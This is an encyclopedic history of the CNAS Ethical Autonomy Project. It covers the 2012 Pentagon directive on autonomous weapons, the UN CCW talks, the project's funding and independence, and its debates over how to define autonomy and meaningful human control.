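# The CNAS Ethical Autonomy Project, 2014–2017

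## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and Scharre's part in it, 2008–2013

The Ethical Autonomy Project was a small research project on autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets on their own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan national security think tank in Washington, announced it in October 2014 with Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz and Ben FitzGerald as co-directors. As a Pentagon official, Scharre had led the group that drafted Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (November 2012), the first American policy on such weapons.

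Since May 2014, states have discussed the same weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts certain weapons because of the harm they do to soldiers or civilians. The talks moved slowly. In *Army of None*, a Carnegie Council talk about his book of that name, Scharre (2018) estimated that delegates had spent about five weeks on the subject in total. The first year was spent convincing everyone that the subject was not drones, most of which have a human pilot on the ground who decides when to fire.

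The directive classified weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets that a human operator has selected. One example in Scharre's talk is the high-speed anti-radiation missile. A pilot learns of an enemy radar and launches the missile, which follows the radar's signal to hit it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy, a one-way drone, is an example. Its crew need not know where any radar is. They send it to an area where radars are likely, and it searches for hours and destroys any it finds.

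A human-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, works this way in its automatic mode. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the operator switches that mode on when more threats are coming in than a human can track. The directive's glossary classifies such weapons as autonomous, so the ability to stop a weapon does not make it semi-autonomous. In the terms used in much of the public debate, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for a person's decision before it attacks, "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it, and "out of the loop" otherwise.

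### How the policy came about

Scharre had led a reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He told TIME that his interest in robots began in Iraq in 2007, when his unit came across a roadside bomb. He expected a technician in a heavy suit, but the bomb squad sent a little robot. From 2008 to 2013, according to his author's note at Just Security, he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the secretary's civilian staff.

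Most of that work concerned ordinary drones. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted more of them than some service chiefs wanted to buy. Defense Secretary Robert Gates sided with the commanders, and Scharre's job was to get the bureaucracy to comply. Questions about autonomy came up on the side, and colleagues looked to Scharre when they did. In 2009 the Air Force published the *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan, 2009–2047*, which predicted machines that would react in micro- or nanoseconds while humans merely monitored them. The plan called on political and military leaders to settle the legal and ethical questions in the near term, before the technology took its own path. Scharre recalls in his book *Army of None* (2018) that "there was no policy on autonomy" and that nobody had begun to discuss one.

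Scharre helped write the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems, which included a stopgap policy that, for the foreseeable future, humans would keep control over the use of force and the choice of individual targets. He calls this the first official Pentagon policy statement on lethal autonomy and admits that it had little substance.

In the spring of 2011 the department convened a working group of officers and civilians, led by Scharre, to write a fuller policy. *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), a news item in the journal *Industrial Robot*, reports David Ochmanek, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, as saying that the work took 18 months and involved the Joint Staff, the acquisitions office, the General Counsel's office, the military services and the research community. Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the policy on 21 November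 2012. In the book's chapter on approving autonomous weapons, Scharre discloses his own role in a single parenthesis, then describes what the policy does. He says more about the gap it filled than about how the offices bargained over its clauses.

According to *A human touch* (Saxon 2016), by Dan Saxon of Leiden University College, who writes as an outsider to the drafting, the drafters based the directive's central definition of autonomy on selecting and engaging targets because they wanted to concentrate on lethality, the function where human judgment and the law of armed conflict both apply. That fits Scharre's view that calling a machine "autonomous" means nothing until one names the task. The directive doesn't cover an aircraft just because it can land itself.

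Saxon and Scharre disagree about how well the directive separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. Saxon thinks the difference is wearing away. His example is the Navy's long-range anti-ship missile, which the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous although it can fly hundreds of miles and destroy a target without human oversight. Scharre's description of the same missile starts earlier, with a person who picks out an enemy ship, perhaps from satellite images. The missile then finds its own way around threats. Scharre has the better case on the directive's wording, because the classification depends on whether a person selects the target before launch. But Saxon's concern is still valid, because nobody can check after launch that the missile has found the ship the operator meant.

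### What the 2012 text requires

The Department of Defense's fifteen-page *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, lethal or not, with or without a crew on board. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed unmanned vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (by wire or laser, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance.

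The directive requires designers of all these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". Frank Kendall, who as the Pentagon's acquisition chief was later one of three officials with a vote on new autonomous weapons, admitted to Scharre that the term was undefined. Kendall was unsure whether the human decision belonged at the moment of firing or earlier, when someone accepts the rules the machine will use to identify something as hostile.

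The directive's testing rules require developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or request further input from an operator. It must also resist takeover by outsiders. Operators need an interface they can easily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, they must test again to check that the safety features are undamaged, and separately test any new operating state.

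Three classes of use need only the approval that any new weapon needs:

- Semi-autonomous weapons may apply any kind of force against any lawful target. On an unmanned vehicle they must not go on to choose new targets when the communications link fails.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons may defend a manned base or a manned vehicle against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They may not select humans as targets.
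- Autonomous weapons may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against equipment.

For any other use, the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre explains that formal development is roughly the point at which heavy spending begins. At the first review, they check the design, the safeguards, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. At the second, they require test results, trained operators and a completed legal review. If the military need is urgent, they may ask the deputy secretary to waive these requirements, except the legal review.

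Suppose the Navy wants a drone, call it the Petrel, that patrols a stretch of sea, compares each vessel with a stored library of enemy missile boats, and fires on a match. Its designers expect the enemy to jam the radio link, so the Petrel will not ask permission. It carries guided weapons and no exemption fits, so the directive applies. The crew has chosen an area and a type of boat, but no particular boat and no known group of boats, which makes the Petrel an autonomous weapon system. (Had the crew located a flotilla and launched the Petrel against it, they would have selected a "specific target group", and the weapon would count as semi-autonomous.)

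None of the ordinary classes covers the Petrel. It fires missiles, while the rules for unsupervised weapons permit only something like jamming. Adding a supervisor who could stop it would not qualify it either, because it searches for targets far from any ship or base it could be defending. The Navy may still do research and build prototypes freely. After that, it must go to the three senior officials, and again once the Petrel works.

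With either of two small changes, the Petrel would need only ordinary approval. If it carried a jammer instead of missiles, it could attack enemy radars with nobody watching. If its software sent the operator a picture and waited for the operator to choose, it could even sink boats and kill their crews, provided that it attacked no new targets when the link went down.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

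So the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. Scharre compares the three ordinary classes to a green light and the senior review to a yellow one, with no red light. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the text. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 reissue, says the omission is intentional. In his reading, human judgment means that an accountable person makes an informed decision before force is used. A commander who authorises a mission can meet that standard without approving each shot.

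Many people, including some military officers, have believed otherwise. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, collected examples in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy gave the military no authority to have a human out of the loop. "He is simply wrong," Allen writes. The directive expressly exempts defences of the kind Pelini worked on from the senior review. His belief is closer to the 2011 roadmap, which promised human control over individual targets, than to the directive that followed it.

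The lack of reviews may have strengthened the belief. Kendall told Scharre that no weapon had come close to triggering the review, and according to Allen, no part of the department had tried to get one through by 2022. Allen takes this as proof of how demanding the review is. Scharre later gave Freedburg (2023) a simpler explanation in *DoD's Clarified AI Policy Flashes 'Green Light' for Robotic Weapons*, saying that the old directive required a review but "didn't explain how to do the process". Both may be right, but the lack of attempts is poor evidence of how strictly officials would have applied the review.

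### Reception

On 19 November 2012, two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. The ethicist Wendell Wallach allowed that the timing might be a coincidence, but in *Terminating the Terminator* (2013) he still read the directive as an attempt to calm the public and block restrictions. Ochmanek denied any connection with the report. The directive took eighteen months to draft, so it could not have been written in the two days after the report appeared, but the Pentagon could still have timed its release in response.

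The two organisations responded in 2013 with Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. They welcomed the policy as the first by any country and approved of its attention to the ways such weapons can fail. They also described it as "in effect a moratorium" and credited it with a basic requirement for a human in the loop. Stop Killer Robots repeats this mistaken reading on its page *New US policy*. Human Rights Watch took the list of ordinary uses as a prohibition on everything else and the senior review as a waiver of that prohibition, whereas in the policy's text senior review is a second route to approval.

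Their list of the policy's gaps holds up better. The policy covered the Defense Department but not the CIA, which ran its own drone strikes. It did not rule out exports. It would lapse within ten years unless the department renewed it, although the amended text of May 2017, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, no longer has an expiry clause. It was also unclear what "appropriate" judgment required, for example whether one operator in charge of a dozen supervised weapons would be enough.

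Mark Gubrud, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which also wanted a broad ban, did not see the directive as a moratorium. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) called the policy "at first glance a stony rejection" of a ban. On a closer look he liked some parts, such as the decision to count supervised weapons as autonomous, and he summed up the scheme as letting machines target machines and men target men. But he noted that weapons that hunt people remained possible, and that the drafters had written guidelines for approving them.

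Gubrud's later essay for ICRAC, *US killer robot policy*, is harsher. A Pentagon spokesman had told him that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything" and that the expiry date was routine. Gubrud also pointed out that Carter, in an earlier job, had commissioned a Defense Science Board report critical of obstacles to autonomy within the department. He argued that a semi-autonomous weapon that finds, tracks and ranks targets needs only a trivial modification to fire without its operator. Scharre comes close to conceding this in his book. He classes the British Brimstone missile as semi-autonomous but writes that a better engine, one that let it loiter in search of targets, would be enough to make it autonomous.

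The drafters' stated purpose was to reduce the chance and the consequences of "unintended engagements", attacks on people or things that no operator meant to hit, mainly through testing. Ochmanek called the directive "for once, out ahead of events" and said that no current programme would produce an autonomous weapon. An official who had worked on the draft complained that outsiders always raised the hardest cases. One example was a machine choosing between two cars, one with an ally inside and one with an enemy, and the official said, "We don't want to build a robot for that."

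Human Rights Watch replied, in effect, that testing was not enough of a safeguard. Nobody can rehearse everything an adaptive enemy might do, so no trial can establish that a weapon will spare civilians in all circumstances. This is true of other complex weapons as well. It is a stronger objection to a promise of safety than to a policy of reducing risk, which is all the drafters offered. But the campaigners wanted a rule for cases in which the risk is not worth taking, and the directive leaves those cases to three officials.

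Lawyers disputed the ban itself. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, argued that *Losing Humanity* confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, with lawful weapons that someone may use unlawfully, such as a rifle fired at a civilian. Human Rights Watch further objected that a country's voluntary restraint may not last once its rivals deploy such weapons. Robert Work, who became deputy secretary in 2014 and could therefore grant the urgent-need waiver, more or less agreed. He told Scharre that if adversaries fought at machine speed and left the United States at a disadvantage, "we might have to rethink our theory of the case".

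In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a binding international ban. The campaign had more than sixty member organisations by the time Scharre's book appeared. Scharre left the Pentagon for CNAS in 2013.

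## How the project was founded and funded in 2014

Scharre's first job at CNAS was running the 20YY Warfare Initiative, a multi-year programme on how new technology would change war. CNAS (2014) announced his appointment on 6 January 2014. His last Pentagon post had been special assistant to the under secretary for policy.

### The 20YY initiative and its first report

Robert Work, then the chief executive of CNAS, and Shawn Brimley, the director of studies, published the first report, *20YY*, on 22 January 2014. *20YY* starts from guided weapons. An unguided shell or bomb usually misses, and misses by more the farther it travels, so armies used to need masses of guns and aircraft to hit anything at long range. A guided weapon corrects its course in flight and is as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions American forces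 used in the 1991 Gulf War and nearly two thirds of those they used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

By 2014 other countries were catching up. China could reach American bases across East Asia with ballistic missiles, and Iran was passing guided weapons to Hezbollah. A crewed ship or aircraft needs stealth, long range or strong defences to survive accurate salvos, and all of these are expensive. Crews are expensive too, and compensation per active-duty service member rose 57 per cent between 2001 and 2012. Even if growth slowed to its historical rate, personnel costs could take 46 per cent of the defence budget by 2021, up from 34 per cent in 2012. Work and Brimley concluded that American forces would shrink as their enemies became more dangerous.

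Work and Brimley proposed using robots. An unmanned aircraft has no crew to protect, so a commander can risk losing it. They imagined swarms of cheap machines that would jam and overwhelm an enemy's defences and keep fighting even after heavy losses. People would stay at a safe distance, direct the mission and approve lethal attacks. Work and Brimley conceded that a drone built for defended airspace might cost as much as a crewed aircraft. The savings therefore depended on training, upkeep and the swarms, which were still largely an idea. They also warned that commercial companies were developing most of the technology, so America's rivals could get it too.

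Work and Brimley adapted the name "20YY" from the 20XX war games, which the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sponsored from 1995 to 2000. The players fought an equally advanced enemy in an unspecified year, so that nobody would waste time arguing about dates. Similarly, 20YY stands for the unknown year in which robots become central to combat, a change that Work and Brimley called "no longer a matter of if, but only a matter of when".

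Work and Brimley wrote very little about ethics. They predicted debates about the "ethical and moral implications" of combining crewed and robotic forces, and they worried that soldiers might feel pressure from their leaders to take drugs that improve mental performance. They wrote one paragraph on crisis stability, the chance that rivals get through a confrontation without a war that neither wants. Commanders of crewed ships and aircraft have developed norms of behaviour over decades of encounters, but no such norms exist for drones. In September 2013 a Chinese drone flew towards the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls, and Japan sent up F-15 fighters. Work and Brimley thought such encounters could easily escalate by accident, and that leaders would have to develop new norms.

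Although they thanked Scharre for his contributions, they also made the common mistake about the 2012 directive, writing that current guidelines required a human in the loop for offensive lethal decisions. One of their endnotes is closer to the directive's text.

Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had served in the State and Defense Departments, already opposed a ban on autonomous weapons when he considered what the report implied for a treaty. Waxman (2014), in *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age*, found support for his view in the technology's commercial origins and the many possible degrees of human involvement, which would make it hard for states to agree on where to draw a line. But he regretted that the report dealt so briefly with deterrence and crisis stability.

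The initiative's wider agenda did include these subjects. Scharre and Brimley (2014) asked what principles should guide the development of weapons with autonomous functions and how unmanned systems would affect decisions to use force. They raised these questions near the end of *20YY*, an article that shares its main title with the report and is mostly about the military advantages of swarms.

Work got the chance to act on the report in April 2014, when the Senate confirmed him as deputy secretary of defense. He made the "third offset" his main effort in that job. An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an enemy's other strengths. The United States had pursued two before, relying on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and on guided weapons and stealth from the 1970s. The third centred on robotics and autonomy and was meant to restore the lead that Work and Brimley had described as eroding.

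In her foreword to *Building the Future Force* (Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues, 2018), CNAS co-founder Michèle Flournoy called the 20YY report the strategy's "intellectual foundation". Flournoy was writing a tribute to Brimley, who had died that January, and the claim is CNAS's account of its own influence, but it is credible because the same man wrote the report and ran the strategy. Some of the ideas were older. Brimley and colleagues credit Michael Vickers, who in 1993 wrote a Pentagon paper on what would happen when other states had guided weapons as good as America's.

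### From the Geneva talks to the launch

Meanwhile, Scharre was taking part in the debate over a ban. In late February he attended a conference on autonomous military technologies at Chatham House, a London think tank. In *Reflections on the Chatham House Autonomy Conference* (2014), he sorted the objections he had heard into three kinds. Some speakers feared that autonomous weapons would kill civilians unlawfully. Others thought it wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, even if it killed only enemy soldiers. A third worry was that two countries' autonomous systems might interact in ways that started a war by accident or made one uncontrollable. He noted that many people took this last danger seriously but nobody discussed it in much depth.

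He added his own practical objection that a flaw in an autonomous weapon could affect every weapon of that type at once, whereas a soldier who fires on friendly troops makes one mistake. If a person has to authorise each attack, others can hear about the first mistake and adjust.

Scharre was nevertheless doubtful about a ban. The difference between an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon may lie entirely in the software, which inspectors cannot see from outside and states are unlikely to hand over. Countries that obeyed a ban could therefore lose an advantage to countries that cheated. He suggested that a non-binding norm or set of best practices might be better. He limited this argument to weapons aimed at vehicles, radars and other equipment, and reported that nobody at the conference had defended using fully autonomous lethal weapons against people. He therefore had a tentative view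 on regulation more than seven months before the ethics project began.

The first CCW meeting on the subject took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. The treaty's members work by consensus, so any one of them could have prevented it. The fullest account is *Report on Activities* (2014) by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to Wareham, more than eighty governments attended, a record for such a meeting. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. No government said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel spoke about why such systems might be desirable.

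Scharre spoke on the first afternoon as an invited expert from CNAS. The CCW (2014) agenda listed his subject as existing systems and whether there was a trend towards more autonomy. He told delegates that states needed "rules for the road". He also advised them not to think of machines as making decisions, since machines only respond to inputs. In the discussion afterwards, the American delegation said much the same, explaining that people set the criteria and a weapon matches what it detects against them.

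Most of the states that spoke wanted to keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 had introduced in 2013. The United States kept to the directive's wording, "appropriate" human judgment. Wareham regarded human control as the main point of agreement. CNAS's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, a commentary published in July 2014, praised the discussion but described "a strong sense of confusion" about what the delegates were discussing. The two accounts are compatible, because governments can agree on a phrase that none of them has defined. A think tank with technical knowledge could help reduce that confusion.

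CNAS issued its press release about the Ethical Autonomy Project on 28 October, but the project was already public by then. On 26 October, Waxman (2014) wrote in *New CNAS Program on Autonomous Weapons*, a post on the law blog Lawfare, that CNAS had announced it "last week", and he quoted part of the description from the CNAS website.

In the release, CNAS (2014) promised reports, public events and a "clearinghouse for research produced by all sides". The project was to help states, activists, academics and militaries with the legal, moral and strategic questions that autonomous weapons raise. In practice, the clearinghouse was a web page where CNAS offered a bibliography, with links to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Pentagon's directive. Waxman called the collection "very rich and helpful".

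The release dates the first CCW talks to May 2013, a year too early, and the text that Waxman copied has the same error. UN Geneva's summary, *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014), describes the May 2014 meeting as the very first step. The mistake may come from a debate on 30 May 2013, when states discussed the weapons in a different UN body, the Human Rights Council. Only weeks after the release, the project gave the correct date in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler 2014), and it did so again in a working paper the following March (Horowitz and Scharre 2015).

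### Three directors and two programmes

The three co-directors had worked together before, and Work and Brimley thanked all of them in the 20YY report. Scharre knew the Pentagon's policy from working there. Horowitz was an associate professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania and a part-time fellow at CNAS. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) is about how new military technology spreads between countries, and Work and Brimley cited it to explain why armed forces may find robots hard to adopt even when the robots are cheap.

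Ben FitzGerald directed CNAS's Technology and National Security Program. In September 2013 he, Brimley and Kelley Sayler had published *Game Changers*, a report on disruptive technology and American defence strategy. He also co-wrote a *Foreign Policy* article that month on the Chinese drone near the Senkaku islands. His experience was therefore in defence technology generally rather than in the debate over a ban. Later accounts of the project often leave him out, probably because Horowitz and Scharre signed its main papers without him.

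Horowitz and colleagues describe the project as a joint endeavour of FitzGerald's programme and the 20YY initiative, so two of its directors also headed its parent programmes. Sayler, a research associate, also worked on the project. This arrangement let CNAS start an ethics project without hiring a new team, but it also gave the ethics work the same director as the programme on preparing for robotic war.

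### The money

The known outside funding was small. The MacArthur Foundation's grants database, on its page *Center for a New American Security*, lists a grant of $100,000 over two years from 2014. The grant is listed under a different name, "The Ethical Autonomous: Legal, Moral and Policy Concerns Regarding Autonomous Weapons", but its subject and dates fit the project, and the project's papers thank MacArthur for making the work possible. The foundation expected the project to "inform and shape the debate" on what the weapons are, why countries might develop them and how to regulate them.

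That July CNAS received a much larger grant. The Hewlett Foundation's *Center for a New American Security* (2014) records $380,000 for one year to build a network of technology and security experts who would work on keeping the internet secure and open. The table compares the two grants with others for projects from the same period.

| Funder and year | Purpose | Amount | Term | Approximate amount per year |
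|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation, 2012 | American strategy in Asia | $350,000 | 25 months | $168,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation, 2014 | Autonomous weapons | $100,000 | 2 years | $50,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation, 2014 | Cyber experts' network | $380,000 | 1 year | $380,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation, 2015 | Women's leadership in national security | $200,000 | 18 months | $133,000 |

Fifty thousand dollars a year would not have paid three directors and a research associate for much of their time. Either CNAS must have covered the rest from other funds, or the directors must have done the work alongside their other jobs. General grants are one possible source. The Hewlett Foundation's *Center for a New American Security* (2016) records a grant of $1 million over two years that CNAS could spend as it chose, though this came late in the project.

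It is less clear who paid for the 20YY initiative. Work and Brimley thanked colleagues in their report but named no funder. CNAS now publishes a list of its donors, with Northrop Grumman, Microsoft and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency among the largest, but the list covers October 2023 to September 2024 and does not show who supported a particular programme ten years earlier.

### How independent was it?

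Waxman recommended watching the project closely because CNAS had "such strong links" to the Defense Department, and he mentioned Scharre's role in the directive. He meant that the project might influence policy. The same links are a reason to ask how freely its researchers could criticise that policy, since researchers who hope for a government job have some reason to be tactful about the government, whoever pays for their research. Robert Work had left CNAS that spring for the Pentagon's second-highest post. Flournoy, who had once held the Pentagon's top policy job, became chief executive of CNAS in the summer. In a December fundraising letter (CNAS, 2014), she called launching CNAS's people into public service "a core part of our mission".

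Critics have paid more attention to the donors. The Center for International Policy, a Washington research group, found that the US government and defence contractors gave more than $1 billion to fifty leading think tanks between 2014 and 2019, as the online foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft (2020) reported. Nearly all of it went to the RAND Corporation. CNAS came second with $8.9 million, or about $1.5 million a year, which is roughly thirty times the yearly value of the MacArthur grant.

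In *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021), the Revolving Door Project accused CNAS of making recommendations that benefited its donors without disclosing the connection. In a 2018 report, CNAS urged the Air Force to buy 50 to 75 more B-21 bombers, which Northrop Grumman makes. In another case, the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the rules on drone exports. CNAS later included some of the study's findings in a public report that recommended looser rules.

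CNAS disputes that donors influence its conclusions. Communications officer Cole Stevens told Responsible Statecraft that the organisation takes no institutional positions and "rigorously adheres" to a policy of intellectual independence (*American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS*, 2021). Flournoy had spoken more openly about the risk in 2014, saying that "every funder has intent" and that a think tank has to keep that bias out of its analysis.

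None of the critics' examples involves the Ethical Autonomy Project. Its named funder was a private foundation with no weapons to sell, and the project's directors disclosed the grant in their papers. The views CNAS already held are a stronger reason for caution. Its chief executive and director of studies had declared robotic war inevitable and urged the Pentagon to prepare for it. Nine months later, CNAS described the ethics project as a search for an "appropriate balance" between ethics, strategic stability, technological opportunities and "future warfighting needs". That aim is reasonable for people who think some autonomous weapons are acceptable, but someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person would not agree to balance that principle against military needs.

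## What the project produced, 2014–2016

The project's earliest paper was a short primer for CCW delegates. Horowitz and colleagues released it on 10 November 2014, the week delegates were discussing the treaty's agenda for 2015. They urged states to hold another round of talks on autonomous weapons and to use it for technical questions and terminology. States met again in April 2015, though there is no evidence that the primer influenced them.

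Nine days later, on 19 November, Horowitz and Scharre addressed a wider audience in an article for Politico (2014). They accused some activists of blurring the distinction between "killer robots" and guided munitions, and warned that a ban covering both would outlaw weapons that had greatly reduced civilian casualties. Most of the project's later work on definitions was an attempt to clarify that distinction.

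### Three dimensions of autonomy

Experts had proposed many scales of "levels of autonomy", but these rarely matched. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, replaced the single scale with three dimensions that vary independently. The first is the relation between person and machine, with the human in, on or out of the loop. The second is the machine's complexity, which ranges from a toaster to a robot that teaches itself to walk. The third is the task the machine performs. A toaster and a landmine are both simple and both work unattended, so the landmine is far more dangerous only because of its task.

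The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars, shows why it helps to keep the dimensions separate. Nobody supervises it after launch, so the human is out of the loop. It is not especially complex, and its seeker may be no more sophisticated than that of an ordinary homing missile. People choose the area and the kind of target, and the Harpy's task is to find a radar that fits and attack it. A much more sophisticated missile could have less autonomy if it used image recognition only to make sure it hit the tank its operator had picked.

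The Harpy can operate more freely mainly because it can stay in the air longer. It can fly 500 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search. The high-speed anti-radiation missile also homes in on radars, but it covers 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour and flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a pilot who fired it without knowing of a radar would probably waste it.

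Scharre and Horowitz classified existing weapons by how targets are selected and engaged, because nearly everyone who wrote about autonomous weapons focused on that task. As evidence, they cited the project's own online bibliography, which they described as comprehensive.

Scharre and Horowitz also found in this paper that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with human-supervised autonomous modes, the figure that the project repeated most often. Their appendix lists sixteen systems, six for air and missile defence and ten that protect vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles. They used manufacturers' websites, military fact sheets and the defence press to identify the countries that used each system.

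The appendix lists twenty-nine of the thirty countries as users of at least one system. The other, South Africa, seems to be included because of the LEDS-150, a vehicle defence made there that was due in 2015 and had no confirmed buyer. One passage in the paper allows for this by referring to countries that "employ or have in development" such a system, but elsewhere all thirty are said to "operate" them. The true number could easily be higher, because twenty-five navies used the Phalanx gun and the appendix names only sixteen of its users. The appendix records ownership but not how often crews switched on the automatic modes.

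Scharre and Horowitz also rewrote the 2012 directive's definitions. They defined an autonomous weapon system as one whose users intend it to select and engage targets that no person has specifically decided to attack. They left the directive's supervised and semi-autonomous categories largely unchanged.

They spelled out the human decision because some critics had argued that a homing missile "selects" whatever its seeker steers it towards. They wrote that if the first homing torpedo, the German Wren of the Second World War, counted as autonomous, then "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing".

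They also held that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because people are worried about future ones. Their own definition only just passes this test. It counts the Phalanx and everything else in their appendix as autonomous weapons, and they had to call these a "notable exception". They pointed out that crews use these systems narrowly, against objects rather than people, and can physically disable them. They identified two other weapons in service that chose their own targets without supervision, the Harpy and the PMK-2. The PMK-2 is a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes.

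### Gubrud's objection

Mark Gubrud had criticised the directive from the start and had been arguing with Horowitz and Scharre about homing missiles since their Politico article. On 12 April 2015, the day before the second CCW meeting opened, Gubrud (2015) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that their new definition "clarifies very little". He said that if a weapon is semi-autonomous whenever a human has nominated the target, even the Terminator of the films might qualify.

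Gubrud's main argument was about the word "decision", which Scharre and Horowitz preferred to reserve for people. He described what the Navy's long-range anti-ship missile has to do as it approaches an unknown ship. Its sensors collect radar and infrared signals, which weather and enemy countermeasures may degrade. Its computers compare the signals with a database and produce a score, and the missile attacks if the score is high enough. Engineers cannot set the threshold at certainty, because the missile would then never attack. It may therefore accept the wrong ship as a target, and no person takes part in that judgement.

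Gubrud wanted to call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention. That definition would include many homing missiles, and a treaty would have to list the types it permitted, such as supervised defences against incoming munitions. Scharre and Horowitz had answered an earlier version of his objection in a footnote to their February paper. They saw a significant difference between a munition that homes in on a target someone has chosen and a weapon that searches a wide area for a target. Gubrud responded to their remark about fuss for nothing by saying that the fuss was about the future.

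Both definitions have drawbacks. Gubrud's depends on something engineers can check, but it shifts the whole dispute to which weapons should be exempt. Scharre and Horowitz's is closer to what people ordinarily mean by choosing a target, but it depends on the intentions of whoever fires the weapon. Like the imaginary Petrel drone, a long-range missile is semi-autonomous if its crew fires it at a ship they have found and autonomous if they send it to attack whatever warship is in the area, and an inspector examining the missile could not tell which they intended. Scharre and Horowitz accepted that one has to look at a weapon's doctrine as well as its hardware. That worked well enough for missiles that fly for four minutes. As missiles fly farther and search for longer, more of them will be usable in both ways, and Gubrud's worry about the definition will become harder to dismiss.

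Governments did not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon either. A July commentary from CNAS (2015) reported that some participants at the April meeting counted existing systems as autonomous weapons, while Britain argued that such weapons "do not and may never" exist.

### What meaningful human control requires

The second working paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), came out in March 2015 and dealt with "meaningful human control", the phrase that had dominated the first CCW meeting. Horowitz and Scharre drew on discussions in CNAS working groups and thanked the members without naming them.

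*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer* compares two cases. In the first, an example campaigners had used, a person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires every shot, but nobody would call that control meaningful. In the second, a fighter pilot shoots at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot cannot see the target, may have only seconds to decide, and relies on sensors and computers for all the information. After launch, another computer steers the missile. This resembles the first case, except that the pilot uses the information, together with an understanding of the missile and the wider situation, to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate.

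From cases like this Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful human control:

- The operator makes an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon.
- The operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

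Supporters of a ban had their own definitions. Article 36, the group that introduced the phrase, asked for adequate information about the target area and the likely effects, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. ICRAC, the robot arms control committee for which Gubrud had written, asked for more. It said a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", take an active part in the attack with time to deliberate, and be able to call it off quickly.

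Horowitz and Scharre had a good answer to ICRAC. They argued that soldiers have attacked targets they could not fully see since the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. ICRAC's rule would therefore forbid whole classes of old weapons without identifying what is new about autonomous ones. ICRAC might have replied that the power to stop a rock matters less because a rock does not search for a target. But many campaigners wanted human control to be a rule for all weapons, and such a rule would have to allow for older weapons such as catapults.

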